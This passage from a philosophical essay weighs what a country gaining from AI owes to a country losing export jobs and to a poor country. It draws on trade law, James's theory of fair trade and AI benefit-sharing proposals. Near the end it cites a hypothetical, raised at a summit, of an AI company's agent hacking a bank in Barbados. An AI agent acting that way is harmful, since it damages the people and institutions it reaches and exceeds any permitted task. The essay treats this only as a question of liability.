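Barry and Wisor say that the possibility of compensation is "cold comfort" to losers who have little assurance of getting it. Amartya Sen argued that the Kaldor–Hicks test is redundant if the winners do pay, because nobody is then worse off and we can approve of the change without the test. He found it unconvincing if they don't, because the losers have no reason to care that the winners could have paid.

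The test also counts every dollar equally. Suppose a policy gave each person in A $100 and cost each person in C $160, a fifth of their income. It would still pass, because A would gain $10 billion in total and C would lose only $8 billion.

Hicks defended the compensation test by arguing that if a government keeps choosing policies that pass it, most people will gain more over the years than they lose. That is reasonable for small changes within one country, where someone who loses a little from a trade agreement may gain from the next railway. But a clerk who loses a whole career can't count on later policies to make up for it, and there is no world government whose later decisions could compensate the people of B.

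### What trade rules provide

Trade law provides for compensation between countries for broken or withdrawn promises, but not for lost customers. Members of the WTO promise one another not to raise certain tariffs above a fixed level. The WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules* sets out the rules for withdrawing such a promise under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A country that wants to do so must negotiate with its main suppliers, and the deal may include "compensatory adjustment", usually lower tariffs on other products. If the talks fail, the country may go ahead anyway, but the suppliers may then withdraw promises of about the same value.

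WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII* contains a formula for one kind of case. Suppose A has promised a low tariff on all of B's shirts, and now wants to limit it to $800 million worth a year. B's sales in the last three years were $950 million, $1,000 million and $1,050 million. The rules take the higher of two estimates of future sales:

- the three-year average plus 10%, or plus the growth rate if that is higher: $1,100 million
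- the latest year's sales plus 10%: $1,155 million

A must base its compensation on $355 million, the difference between $1,155 million and the quota, even though B currently sells only $250 million more than the quota allows. The same document helps small exporters by guaranteeing a place in the talks to the country whose exports depend most on the promise. B's bookkeeping would fall under a separate agreement on services, which has a similar procedure.

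None of this helps B if A's banks switch to software, because A has not withdrawn any promise. The nearest thing in trade law is a complaint against a government measure that breaks no rule but upsets another country's reasonable expectations. In 1950 a GATT working party sided with Chile in a case of this kind. Australia had promised to admit a Chilean fertiliser without a tariff, then stopped subsidising it while continuing to subsidise a rival product. If A promised B access for its office services and then subsidised the software that replaced them, B could try a similar argument. But B could complain only about the subsidy, so the argument would not help if the software were unsubsidised.

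Safeguards don't help B either. These are temporary tariffs or quotas that a country may impose when a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. They normally last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the country must try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries. They protect producers from imports, whereas B's problem is that A has stopped importing.

A country that loses a WTO dispute has to change the offending measure. If it takes too long, it can offer compensation, usually better access to its market. If the two sides can't agree, the winner may retaliate. Neither remedy normally covers losses from before the ruling. Countries rarely settle disputes with money, though in 2014 the United States paid $300 million to a Brazilian cotton institute to end a dispute about American cotton subsidies.

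Trade law leaves each government to look after its own displaced workers. Since 1962 the US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance has offered retraining and income support to people who lose their jobs because of foreign competition. The evidence on whether it works is mixed. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than similar workers over the first four years, partly because they spent some of that time in training. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated the programme's effect using differences in how readily government investigators approved applications, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed it.

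The programme also covered workers displaced by trade but not those displaced by technology, a distinction that Ingram's story makes look arbitrary. If a bank in A moved one clerk's work to B and replaced her colleague with software, a scheme like this would help only the first clerk. The European Union dropped the distinction in 2021, when it extended its fund for workers displaced by globalisation to cover large-scale dismissals caused by automation.

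### How much the losers from Chinese imports received

The best-measured losses from trade are those that Chinese competition caused in the United States. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some had many factories making goods such as furniture and toys, which China had begun to export in huge quantities, and others had few. Imports from China might also have risen because Americans were buying more, so the economists used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the increase that came from China's growing ability to compete.

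They concluded that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, household earnings fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. Much of that increase went on healthcare, disability benefits and pensions, and less than one dollar of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

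Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) estimated that trade with China made the United States about 0.2% better off overall, so the winners could have compensated the losers. For the most part, they didn't. To explain why, Barry and Wisor cite Joseph Stiglitz, who argues that the wealthy groups that pushed for free trade in the United States also oppose the taxes needed to pay for compensation.

People in China gained a great deal from the same trade, so blocking it would have been a poor way to protect American furniture workers. But the case gives B little reason to be optimistic, because the furniture workers could vote in American elections, while B's clerks can't vote in A's.

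### James's theory of fair trade

In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James argues that governments owe the losers from trade much more than this. A country that gives up weaving and buys its cloth abroad takes a risk, because its suppliers may cut it off and its customers may close their markets. According to Cotton's review of the book (2014), James sees uncertainty as the main obstacle to trade, since even countries willing to cooperate may keep their markets closed if they fear that others will cheat. Trade therefore depends on shared expectations, and James regards it as a practice in which countries rely on one another's markets to raise their incomes. Because they create the gains together, each can ask for fair treatment as a participant, apart from any claim based on human rights or need.

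James proposes three principles, which Spruit (2021), in *Charting a new course or running aground*, quotes in full:

- *Collective due care.* Trading nations must protect people against the harms of trade, through temporary trade barriers, compensation or social insurance. "No person's life prospects are to be worse than they would have been" if their society had been closed to trade.
- *International relative gains.* Countries should divide the gains from trade equally, after adjusting for national endowments such as population, resources and level of development, "unless unequal gains flow" to poor countries.
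- *Domestic relative gains.* Each country should divide its share equally among its own people, unless there are special reasons for inequality that each of them could accept.

James's theory includes a principle of compensation, collective due care, and a fair-share view, the equal division of gains. B might therefore have two claims under the theory, one for what it lost and one for its share of what everyone gained.

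### A life in a closed economy

Collective due care compares a person's life with the life she would have had if her country had closed itself to trade, perhaps gradually, around the time she was born. James applies this comparison to Mexican farmers after the North American Free Trade Agreement. Christian Barry (2014) doubts that anyone can make it, in *The regulation of harm in international trade*. To know how a farmer would have fared in a closed Mexico, we would need to know what government the country would have had, whether the United States would have treated Mexican migrants differently, and how much people would have earned from smuggling.

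Barry also argues that the comparison gives the wrong answers. The table adds invented figures to two of his cases. Both farmers lose $1,500 a year because of the agreement.

| | Income before the agreement | Income after it | Income if Mexico had closed | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | $5,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Second farmer | $5,000 | $3,500 | $9,000 | $5,500 |

The first farmer gets nothing because he would have been even worse off in a closed economy. The second gets far more than he lost from the agreement, perhaps because his town would have done well without foreign competition. Barry suspects that most economists would expect a closed economy to be disastrous for nearly everyone. If they are right, hardly anyone would have a claim.

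In *Reply to critics* (2014), James says that his theory can admit several conceptions of harm. Spruit quotes another part of the reply, where James says that the comparison need not be precise, only credible enough to justify social insurance in general. This is a good answer for unemployment insurance, because an insurance office can pay people according to their lost wages without asking how they would have lived in a closed economy. But it doesn't help B calculate what A owes.

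The no-trade baseline is particularly bad for B. If B had never traded, it would have had no foreign customers to lose, but its people would probably earn less than the $5,700 they have now, because AI has reversed only part of their gains from trade. Under collective due care, the average person in B would therefore receive nothing, unless James allowed a comparison with B's position just before AI.

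Another of Barry's objections applies whatever the baseline. Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, and we don't usually think that a new school or a cleaner power station needs the agreement of everyone who loses by it. James replies that privileged people can't reasonably object to a policy that disadvantages them but significantly benefits poorer people. Barry agrees, but says that James has now brought in a wider theory of justice. Barry would rather judge trade policy the same way as taxes or schools, by comparing all feasible alternatives and asking whether a policy undermines a just distribution at home, with some weight for its effects abroad.

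Barry's proposal would work just as well for AI as for trade, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to trade. But nobody can apply it, or Pogge's comparison with just rules, without first deciding what justice requires.

### Which gains to divide

Mathias Risse, who argued against Pogge that the global order has helped the poor, also criticizes James. In their *Critical notice of Aaron James, Fairness in Practice* (2013), Risse and Wollner call James's philosophical approach to trade the most comprehensive so far, but unsuccessful. They think his method of starting from existing practice contributes less to his argument than he claims, and that a theory of justice shouldn't look at trade alone. Wollner's review of *Fairness in Practice* adds that participants in trade disagree about its purpose. This is a serious problem for AI chips, because James thinks the purpose of trade is to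 raise national incomes, while governments that restrict chip exports are plainly pursuing security as well.

Risse and Wollner also doubt that we can tell how much of a country's income comes from trade and how much it would have earned alone. Spruit gives the example of an Australian mine that uses explosives. Even if the explosives are made from Australian materials, the mine's income is perhaps a gain from trade, because gunpowder was invented in China and reached Australia through trade.

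The problem is just as bad for AI. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. If A could not have built its models without such imports, its whole $900 billion is a gain from trade, and dividing it equally among the 200 million people of the three countries would give each person $4,500. If A could have earned $600 billion alone, only $300 billion is left to divide, and each person gets $1,500. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Spruit suggests that James would count only trade since 1945, when countries began to govern it together. That would exclude the gunpowder but include the entire modern chip industry, so it would probably help B and C.

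James's adjustment for endowments has the opposite effect. He counts a country's level of technological development as an endowment and lets countries keep the larger gains their endowments bring. If A's lead in AI is an endowment, A may keep most of the money. But James defines endowments as things the trade relation did not create, and A's lead depends partly on imported chips and foreign customers.

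In *Egalitarian Trade Justice*, Christensen would drop the adjustment, at least for advantages that are due to luck. Rawls denied that talented people deserve a larger share just because they were born talented, and a country's climate or oil seems similarly undeserved. James answers that people's talents are largely products of their society, while national endowments exist before trade. He adds that trade aims only to improve on what countries already have, not to redistribute it. Christensen replies that if this aim strictly limits what fairness can require, it also rules out James's own principle of equal division. If it doesn't, poorly endowed countries may reasonably ask for more. Christensen's reply seems right, but it is harder to apply to AI than to oil, because a country may have a technological lead through luck or because it spent forty years paying for research.

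Christensen also finds a problem with how James would help poor countries. James prefers measures that let them earn more, such as trade privileges, technical help and exemptions from intellectual property rules. Poor countries may keep whatever they gain this way. On Christensen's reading, only rich countries with more than an equal share must hand over the excess. If two rich and two poor countries gain 12 units between them, for example, an equal share is 3 units, and a rich country must hand over anything above that.

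| | Struggling poor country | Successful poor country | Rich country 1 | Rich country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privileges, before sharing | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| No privileges, after sharing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Privileges, before sharing | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Privileges, after sharing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Christensen's proposal | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Trade privileges leave the struggling country with 2 units instead of 3, because the rich countries have less excess to share. Christensen would keep the privileges and take another half unit from each rich country. He admits that James may not have intended the rule Christensen criticises, but the danger is real. If A let poor countries copy its AI inventions freely, B's engineers could build new businesses, but C has few engineers and might get nothing. A's profits would fall, leaving less to share with C. A would have to give C something else,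 and cash or clinics would probably be more useful than another exemption.

### A basic income as a precaution

In *Planning for Mass Unemployment*, James also argues that a society should prepare for machines causing mass unemployment before it happens. The chance is credible, the result would be terrible and a "precautionary basic income" would be relatively cheap, so he thinks it makes sense to introduce one early, much as people buy a fire extinguisher before there is a fire. He thinks this may cost nothing in the long run. Even if it reduces growth, he says the rich world shouldn't worry, because extra income adds less and less to happiness, people give up a lot of time to earn it, and greater security for the less well-off is worth more.

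These reasons apply much better to A than to B. B's average income is $6,000, so growth still makes a big difference to people's lives there. A basic income of $600 a year would cost B $30 billion, a tenth of its national income, and B would have to raise the money before it knew whether the jobs would disappear. The same sum is about 3% of what A gains from AI each year. A could instead promise to pay only if B's exports collapsed.

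James's argument doesn't show that A owes B this promise, because it is about precaution, not blame. A householder has an obvious reason to buy a fire extinguisher for her own kitchen, but she needs a further reason to buy one for her neighbour, such as being the person most likely to start the fire.

### Agreements between states, inventions by firms

Governments negotiated the rules of trade, but companies built most of today's AI without asking other countries. Barry and Wisor count it in the WTO's favour that joining is voluntary and requires the approval of a country's own government. Cotton notes that membership is voluntary only in a weak sense, because a country has to accept the rules as a single package and has no attractive alternative. Even so, B signed a trade agreement, and it never signed anything about AI.

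According to James, a social practice needs repeated interaction, shared expectations, joint control over those expectations and a common purpose. AI development doesn't meet this standard, because country A's developers don't share a purpose with country B's clerks, and country B has no part in governing what those developers build. So even if the principle of equal gains applies to trade, it doesn't follow that it applies to AI development.

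But private companies also do most of the world's trading, and James holds that their rights to do so depend on states, which decide who may trade with whom. When a hospital in B pays for a model on A's servers, that is trade in services, and a theory of fair trade applies to it directly. So the difference weakens the comparison but does not defeat it. B can still complain about A's patents, its trade promises and the terms on which its companies sell AI abroad. It has no claim under an agreement when a bank in A replaces a supplier in B with software. But because there is no agreement, B can also complain that nobody consulted its government, which losers from trade often can't.

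### When a whole country loses

*Fairness in trade I* (Risse 2007) summarises the standard economic theory that trade benefits every country involved, at least in the long run. If so, the losers live alongside winners whom their own government can tax. James's remedies mostly assume this. If trade had cost B's clerks $15 billion but brought other people in B $20 billion, B could compensate the clerks itself and have $5 billion left. If AI costs B as a whole $15 billion, any help for the clerks has to come either from abroad or from people in B who have also gained nothing overall.

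Ricardo's argument still holds, since B will always be relatively good at something, but it shows only that B does better by trading with A than by not trading at all. B could still be worse off than it was before A invented the software. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point about ordinary trade in 2004, when he showed that a country can suffer a lasting loss if a trading partner becomes better at producing what that country exports. AI would be a particularly large case of this.

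If losers from trade have a claim to compensation, this difference calls for stronger duties between countries. The comparison still supports the idea that some people should not have to bear losses so that others can gain. But the usual arrangement, in which each government looks after its own people, does not carry over to AI, because it works only when each country contains enough of the winners. B would still have to answer the objection that losing customers to a better competitor is not a wrong.

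### Tariffs, retaliation and bargaining power

A country can reverse a trade agreement by raising its tariffs again, but no country can reverse an invention. A tariff at B's border would not make A's banks hire B's clerks. Of the two remedies that James offers the losers from trade, protection and compensation, only compensation would help B much, which makes compensation more urgent. But because no country can reverse the invention, it is also harder to hold anyone responsible for the losses. The losers from a trade agreement can point to parliament's vote to sign it, whereas if A had banned the software, another frontier state would probably have developed it.

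The difference therefore weakens any claim that A harmed B by allowing AI, but it strengthens the case for helping B to adapt. *Fortune and Fairness in Global Economic Life* (2017), also by James, argues that the present trade system threatens to confine poorly endowed countries to farming and raw materials, although several countries have grown by deliberately building new industries. B might want to subsidise local software companies, or require its public offices to buy from them. If B can't get its old customers back, A has a strong reason not to use trade rules to block such policies.

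Trade also gives each side something to withhold. If A breaks a promise, B can close its market to some of A's goods, and this threat ultimately enforces the rules. The threat has never worked well for small countries. After Antigua and Barbuda won a dispute about American restrictions on online gambling, a WTO arbitrator in 2007 allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Taxing American imports would mainly have hurt Antigua's own people, so it got permission to suspend American intellectual property rights instead, but the United States kept its restrictions.

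AI could make B's position worse than Antigua's. A would no longer need B's office services, and B could not easily do without A's models. Suspending A's patents would be a weak threat if the models ran on A's servers. The comparison with trade therefore fails on enforcement, since rules that rely on mutual retaliation can't protect a country with nothing to withhold. James's principle of equal gains would also share the weakness of Beitz's early argument, since it covers only what countries produce together.

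B's claim from past reliance still holds. Barry and Wisor argue that workers have a stronger claim to redress if their government's announcements and programmes led them to expect that an industry would flourish. The same could be true between countries. If A spent twenty years urging B to open its markets and specialise in office work, and B trained its young people accordingly, A can't fairly say that B should have known better. This supports help during a transition, such as retraining, rather than permanent payments. C would get very little on this ground because it hardly relied on such encouragement.

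### Catastrophe

Ordinary trade is the wrong comparison for the risk from A's most advanced systems, because importing shirts does not put the exporter's whole population at risk of death. Barry and Wisor define trade as voluntary exchange, so a country that sends its pollution across a border is not trading unless the other country has agreed to take it. The risk from A's systems is more like that pollution, because people in C bear it whether or not they buy anything from A.

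James's discussion of international finance is more helpful. He compares free flows of short-term capital to a biological agent that is economically useful but might cause a highly contagious disease. As Wollner explains the argument, it is wrong to impose a risk on people unless you could compensate them if the harm happened. States can't compensate all the victims of financial crises, so they should restrict the flows. Wollner objects that a state too weak to compensate the victims is probably too weak to impose the controls, and that one strong enough to impose them could probably find a way to compensate the victims.

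That objection has some force for finance, but much less for an AI catastrophe. A can't compensate the dead, however powerful it is, but it may well be able to stop a company on its territory from training a dangerous model. James's rule would therefore require A to prevent risks on that scale. The rule is less strict for smaller accidents. If A's systems might shut down B's power grid for a month and cost B $25 billion, A may run the risk only if it can pay that amount, and B would be wise to confirm beforehand that A has the money.

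## What the choice changes: who pays, who receives and how much

Even if A accepts that it should compensate B and help C, it may be unwilling to spend enough to do both. It then needs to know which duty is stronger and what each would cost.

### How much each duty can demand

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), compare duties that come from having contributed to someone's poverty with duties that come only from being able to help. They write about affluent individuals, but most of their reasoning also applies to rich states. They call a duty stringent if the burden of keeping it is a poor excuse for breaking it, and if anyone who breaks it must do a lot to put things right. The duty not to break a stranger's arm is stringent in both ways, but the duty to be polite isn't, because you may be rude when politeness would be a great burden, and an apology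 is usually enough afterwards.

Barry and Øverland think that helping people in severe need requires only a moderate sacrifice, far less than Singer asks. An example from Peter Unger seems to support Singer. Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti, and he can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting the trolley into the car. It seems clear that he must do so. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, a reply to critics of the book, Barry (2019) argues that this is because Bob exposed his savings to undue risk by tying them up in a car, which is an odd feature of the case. Barry doubts that Bob would have to transfer all his savings online to save a neighbour's sick child.

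A duty not to harm can demand much more than a duty to help. Burri and Christie, in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities* (2019), imagine a mudslide above a village. If you are a bystander, you must miss a film to warn the villagers, but you need not risk your life. Now suppose the village is safe unless you cross a path, and crossing it would set off a bigger slide that would kill two people. Most moral philosophers think you may not cross, even to escape a murderer.

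Barry and Øverland explain the difference by asking what would happen if you were not there. The two villagers would live if you were not on the path, but a bystander's absence would not help them. By this test, A's duty to C is usually the moderate kind, because C would be just as poor if A did not exist.

B's case is harder and resembles another of Barry's examples. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car is in its way. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. The philosopher Fiona Woollard thinks Bob does harm if the car was Victor's, but only allows harm if it was Bob's own. Barry thinks Bob enables harm either way, though taking Victor's car is worse. When a bank in A stops buying from B, it withdraws its own business, which had protected B's clerks from poverty. So on Woollard's view the bank has only allowed the loss, while on Barry's it has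 contributed to the loss in one of the less serious ways. Barry's view gives the clerks a stronger claim than people in C have, but only if the clerks are in severe need. It does little for the average person in B, who still has $5,700.

A might reply that another frontier state would have built the same software. Barry describes ten people who each dump waste in a river and poison Sally, though any five of the loads would have been enough to kill her. None of them made a difference, but each owes compensation. He thinks that knowing you will make no difference weakens the duty not to contribute but doesn't remove it. He also doubts that one polluter could pay only a tiny fraction of the compensation if nobody could collect from the others. So if A has wronged B, it can't assume that it owes only half of the $15 billion just because there are two frontier states.

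The difference in weight hardly matters for sums like this. $15 billion is 0.15% of A's income, which is moderate on almost any definition, though Barry admits that the book doesn't settle how to measure a moderate cost. The difference matters when the cost is very large. Suppose A could avoid endangering other countries only by giving up its most advanced systems, and with them $900 billion a year. A duty to help would probably not require that, but a duty not to kill people might.

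A duty to help can also grow if it is neglected. If affluent people could cheaply prevent a famine and do nothing, Barry thinks they must make greater sacrifices once people start to die. So if A refuses to spend $2 billion on tuberculosis clinics in C, and stopping the resulting epidemic would later cost $200 billion, A can't object that $200 billion is more than a moderate sacrifice.

Barry and Øverland also think Pogge stretches the idea of harm too far, and that rich countries which benefit from unfair rules are often exploiting the poor instead. An exploiter takes advantage of a need it did not create, and may leave the victim better off than if it had stayed away. They therefore consider the duty not to exploit no stricter than the duty to help, which is less helpful to C. Pavlakos (2017), in a review of *Responding to Global Poverty*, objects that a genuine exchange must give each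 side good reasons of its own to take part, so calling a relationship exploitative should raise the moral standard. This seems right when A and C already trade. If A sells C a medical model on terms that C accepts only out of desperation, C can demand better terms as a matter of justice, even though it would be worse off without the model.

### Whether others may enforce it

Mill thought that nobody has a right to another person's beneficence. Barry disagrees when a life is at stake. If Scrooge will not muddy his boots to save a child, Barry thinks we could impose that burden on him and he would have no complaint. In general, others may make someone bear any burden he already had a duty to bear for a person in severe need, whether or not he caused it.

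Burri and Christie go further and argue that if someone culpably refuses to make a small sacrifice to help, others may do as much to him, if it is necessary and proportionate, as to someone who culpably causes the same harm. They accept that a duty to help demands less at the outset, because otherwise people could not live their own lives, but he could have avoided any larger cost by making the small sacrifice. Barry finds this too harsh. He compares a driver who never checked the brakes, and whose car is now heading for you, with a bystander who carelessly failed to warn you. It seems that you may use far more force against the driver.

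Neither B nor C could force A to do much, so between countries the question is mainly which milder measures they may take. If A refuses to help C, C might import unlicensed copies of A's tuberculosis drug. On Barry's principle, A would have no legitimate complaint as long as this cost it no more than it should have spent on C anyway. B might be justified in going somewhat further if A had harmed it. A could still retaliate, whichever principle applied.

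### Three answers to the same example

If A compensates B in full, it sends $15 billion a year, or $300 a head, and owes nothing more. C gets nothing.

If A spends the same $15 billion on beneficence, it should send the money to C. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good. On that assumption, the money does about six times as much good in C as in B. Raising a person in C from $800 to $1,100 adds ln(1,100/800) = 0.318 to their welfare, while restoring a person in B from $5,700 to $6,000 adds ln(6,000/5,700) = 0.051.

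A fair-share view might divide the net gain equally. A's gain of $900 billion minus B's loss of $15 billion leaves $885 billion, or $4,425 for each of the 200 million people. A keeps $442.5 billion for its own people and pays out the rest. B gets more than C because A has to make up B's loss before B's people can be $4,425 better off.

| Rule | A pays per year | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
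| Full compensation for lost exports | $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
| Same sum, spent where it does most good | $15 billion | Nothing | $15 billion |
| Help until C averages $3 a day | $14.75 billion | Nothing | $14.75 billion |
| Equal division of the net gain | $457.5 billion | $236.25 billion | $221.25 billion |

How much compensation A owes depends almost entirely on the baseline. If the right comparison is with fair rules under which people in C would earn $1,000, A owes C $10 billion and may owe B nothing. If A also has to pay for risk, the bill could be many times larger, as in the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of death. The total also depends on how long the loss lasts. If B's clerks find equally good work after five years, A pays $75 billion in total. If they never do, the payments continue indefinitely, unless A hands over shares that earn as much.

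The case for sending the $15 billion to C is less sensitive to its assumptions. If a dollar did the same good for everyone, it would not matter who got the money. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of income, so that it was worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the money would do about 39 times as much good in C as in B. Waste would not easily reverse the ranking either. On the logarithmic assumption, an extra $42 does as much for a person in C as $300 does for a person in B, so A could lose 86% of the money on the way to C and still do as much good as if B received all of it.

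The averages hide how badly some people in B have suffered. Suppose the whole loss falls on three million clerks, whose incomes drop from $6,000 to $1,000. Restoring their incomes would do much more good than giving $300 to everybody in B, but only about a third as much as giving the money to C. The best way to divide $15 billion between the clerks and the people of C would be to raise all their incomes to about $1,094, which gives each clerk only $94. The clerks would come first only if they had become poorer than people in C. Anyone who thinks $94 is an insult to someone who has lost $5,000 probably believes in compensation, or at least thinks that losing an income is much worse than never having had it.

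Beneficence would also require A to give more than $15 billion. That sum costs each person in A $150, and by the same logarithm it does over 100 times as much good in C as it does harm in A. If A kept giving until the harm outweighed the good, everyone in the three countries would end up with more than $50,000, and A would have given away about half its income. This assumes that people in A would keep earning as much as before, which they would not. Under Barry and Øverland's moderate limit, A would stop much sooner. If moderate means 1% of income, A would give at most $100 billion a year, enough to raise C's average income to $2,800.

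Equal division depends on treating the entire gain as shared. If only half of it comes from humanity's common inheritance, and A's people may keep the rest after compensating B, A pays about $236 billion instead of $457.5 billion. Giving more away may also shrink the gain by discouraging A's companies. If they brought in only $500 billion as a result, equal division would still leave everyone $2,425 better off, far more than people in C get from either $15 billion payment.

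The number of claimants matters just as much. Half of the people in the example live in A, so A would keep half of an equal division. If A had to divide $900 billion among the eight billion people in the real world, each would get about $112 and A would keep little more than 1% of the money. A clerk in B who had lost $300 would still be worse off. An equal payment to everyone therefore compensates the losers only if it is large enough to cover their losses, or if A makes up those losses first.

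Dividing the gain equally would also leave the countries very unequal. A's people would have $104,425 each, B's $10,425 and C's $5,225. The average person in A would be about 20 times as rich as the average person in C, down from 125 times before AI.

### Paying on more than one ground

A could act on both grounds by compensating B first and spending the rest on C. Suppose it sets aside $90 billion, a tenth of its gains. B gets $15 billion and C gets $75 billion, or $1,500 a head instead of the $1,800 it would get if B received nothing. On the logarithmic measure of welfare, each person in C loses 0.123 and each person in B gains 0.051, so putting B first still does less good overall. But C loses much less than it would if the whole budget were $15 billion. With a budget of $260 billion, putting B first would not reduce total welfare, because an extra $300 a head would then do as much good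 in B as in C.

Alternatively, A could bring C up to $3 a day and then compensate B. The two payments together come to $29.75 billion, about 3.3% of A's gains, so the order matters only if A is willing to spend less than that. In that case, whom A should pay first depends on whether B's loss was a wrong. If it was, A owes B the money, and a debtor may not give what they owe to a charity instead, even if the charity would put it to better use. But if B merely lost customers to a better competitor, A owes it no debt, and C's people need the money more.

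Compensating first also avoids paying twice for the same hardship. Suppose the seamstress in B used to earn $1,500 a year and now earns nothing. She would need $1,095 a year to reach $3 a day. If one office in A replaces her lost earnings and another, acting separately, gives her the $1,095, she gets $2,595, much more than she used to earn. If A first restores the $1,500, she is already above $3 a day and needs no further help.

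Equal division of the net gain is already a mixed rule, since it gives the same result as paying B $15 billion and then dividing the remaining $885 billion equally. Someone who believes in both compensation and equal shares can therefore accept it without deciding which matters more. It does not account for need, though, because C's people get no more of the surplus than A's.

A's parliament may also be unsure whether A has harmed B at all. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B is right, it might offer $5 billion, much as companies settle lawsuits they could lose. The offer is crude, because B is owed either the full sum or nothing. But it would get B some money quickly and leave more for C than full payment would.

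### Who would pay under the main proposals

Hardly any serious proposals would pay B because it had lost something. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) comes closest in its wording, but its proposal is mostly beneficence. It suggests that AI companies voluntarily sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if these ever exceed roughly 1% of world output. One purpose is to compensate people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, but nobody has to show that the company did anything wrong. The donations would also have to be effective philanthropy, so B's clerks would compete for the money with sick children in C.

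The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* describes an illustrative schedule in which a company starts by donating 1% of any profits above 0.1% of world output, and the rate rises later. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would donate nothing until its profits passed about $120 billion. If a third of A's $900 billion were profit and a single company earned it all, that company would donate $1.8 billion, about an eighth of B's loss. If several companies shared the profit, they might donate nothing.

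A developer could also share its gains by charging low prices. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, argue that this can do more good than making large profits, and that a developer can help poor countries by charging them less than rich ones. This too is beneficence, and it needs no fund or treaty. Companies sometimes do it for commercial reasons, as when OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India in 2025. But a low price doesn't help people in C who have no electricity, and it could hurt B by giving A's banks more reason to replace B's clerks with software. To avoid that, the developer would have to cut its prices less for the banks than for customers in B and C.

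A global dividend fits better with a fair-share view, because everyone gets it whether or not they are poor or have lost anything. Anna Yelizarova, who works on AI benefit sharing, has proposed one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI. Their argument doesn't commit them to a dividend, since they think free services, ordinary markets and new institutions could all help to meet everyone's claim, though they doubt that markets could meet it alone. The weakness of a dividend is that it spreads the money thinly, since a tenth of $900 billion would give everyone in the world only about $11.

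In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three forms that benefit sharing could take: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and a portion of the proceeds. Money suits compensation best, because B can compare it with what it lost. Access suits beneficence, because it may cost A little and be worth a lot to C. Resources would give B or C more independence, but they are also the most likely to worry A's security officials, because a country that can train its own models can also train dangerous ones. Dennis and colleagues propose starting low-risk projects such as digital infrastructure now and leaving more ambitious plans to international talks.

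*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". This is a fair-share view, limited by the safety condition. The framework combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Under this approach, C could have a claim to A's medical models but not to a model that could help design a pathogen.

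The proposal with the most official backing is a United Nations fund. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a plan to give every country an "irreducible minimum" of skills, computing power, data and models. The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop AI. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help some countries move from the lowest tier to the next within two to four years. Because contributions would be voluntary, the fund would depend on beneficence, even though a guaranteed minimum sounds like an entitlement.

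UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the speech, which the United Nations published, he said the $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that in July he promised to present recommendations soon. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for a related UN network. In late November the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December. The full $3 billion would be only a fifth of what B loses in a year.

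| Proposal | Main ground | Payer | Recipient | Trigger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Beneficence | Companies that sign | Undecided | Profits of about 1% of world output, with small sums earlier | Proposal from 2020 |
| Low and differential prices | Beneficence | Developers, through lower profits | Users, especially in poor countries | A developer has transformative AI | Economic research |
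| Global dividend or trust | Fair share | AI companies | Every living person | Large returns from AI | Proposal |
| Three forms of benefit sharing | Any | Frontier states and companies | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | None for low-risk projects | Set of options |
| Oxford framework | Fair share | Depends on the mechanism | Countries that AI might leave behind | Safety and readiness | Research paper |
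| UN fund | Beneficence | Voluntary donors | Developing countries | Enough donations | Proposal, no fund yet |

The clearest support for compensation is a remark by the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, at the November summit, which Barbados hosted with the UN. Asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, she said it should. In that case it is obvious who pays, who was harmed and what triggers the payment, and the claim doesn't depend on how rich the company is. Mottley also wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. At the same summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before they could sell in a market. Barbados could not insist on this alone, but a group of countries with enough customers might be able to, and they could add a duty to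 compensate.

### Building capacity before the losses come

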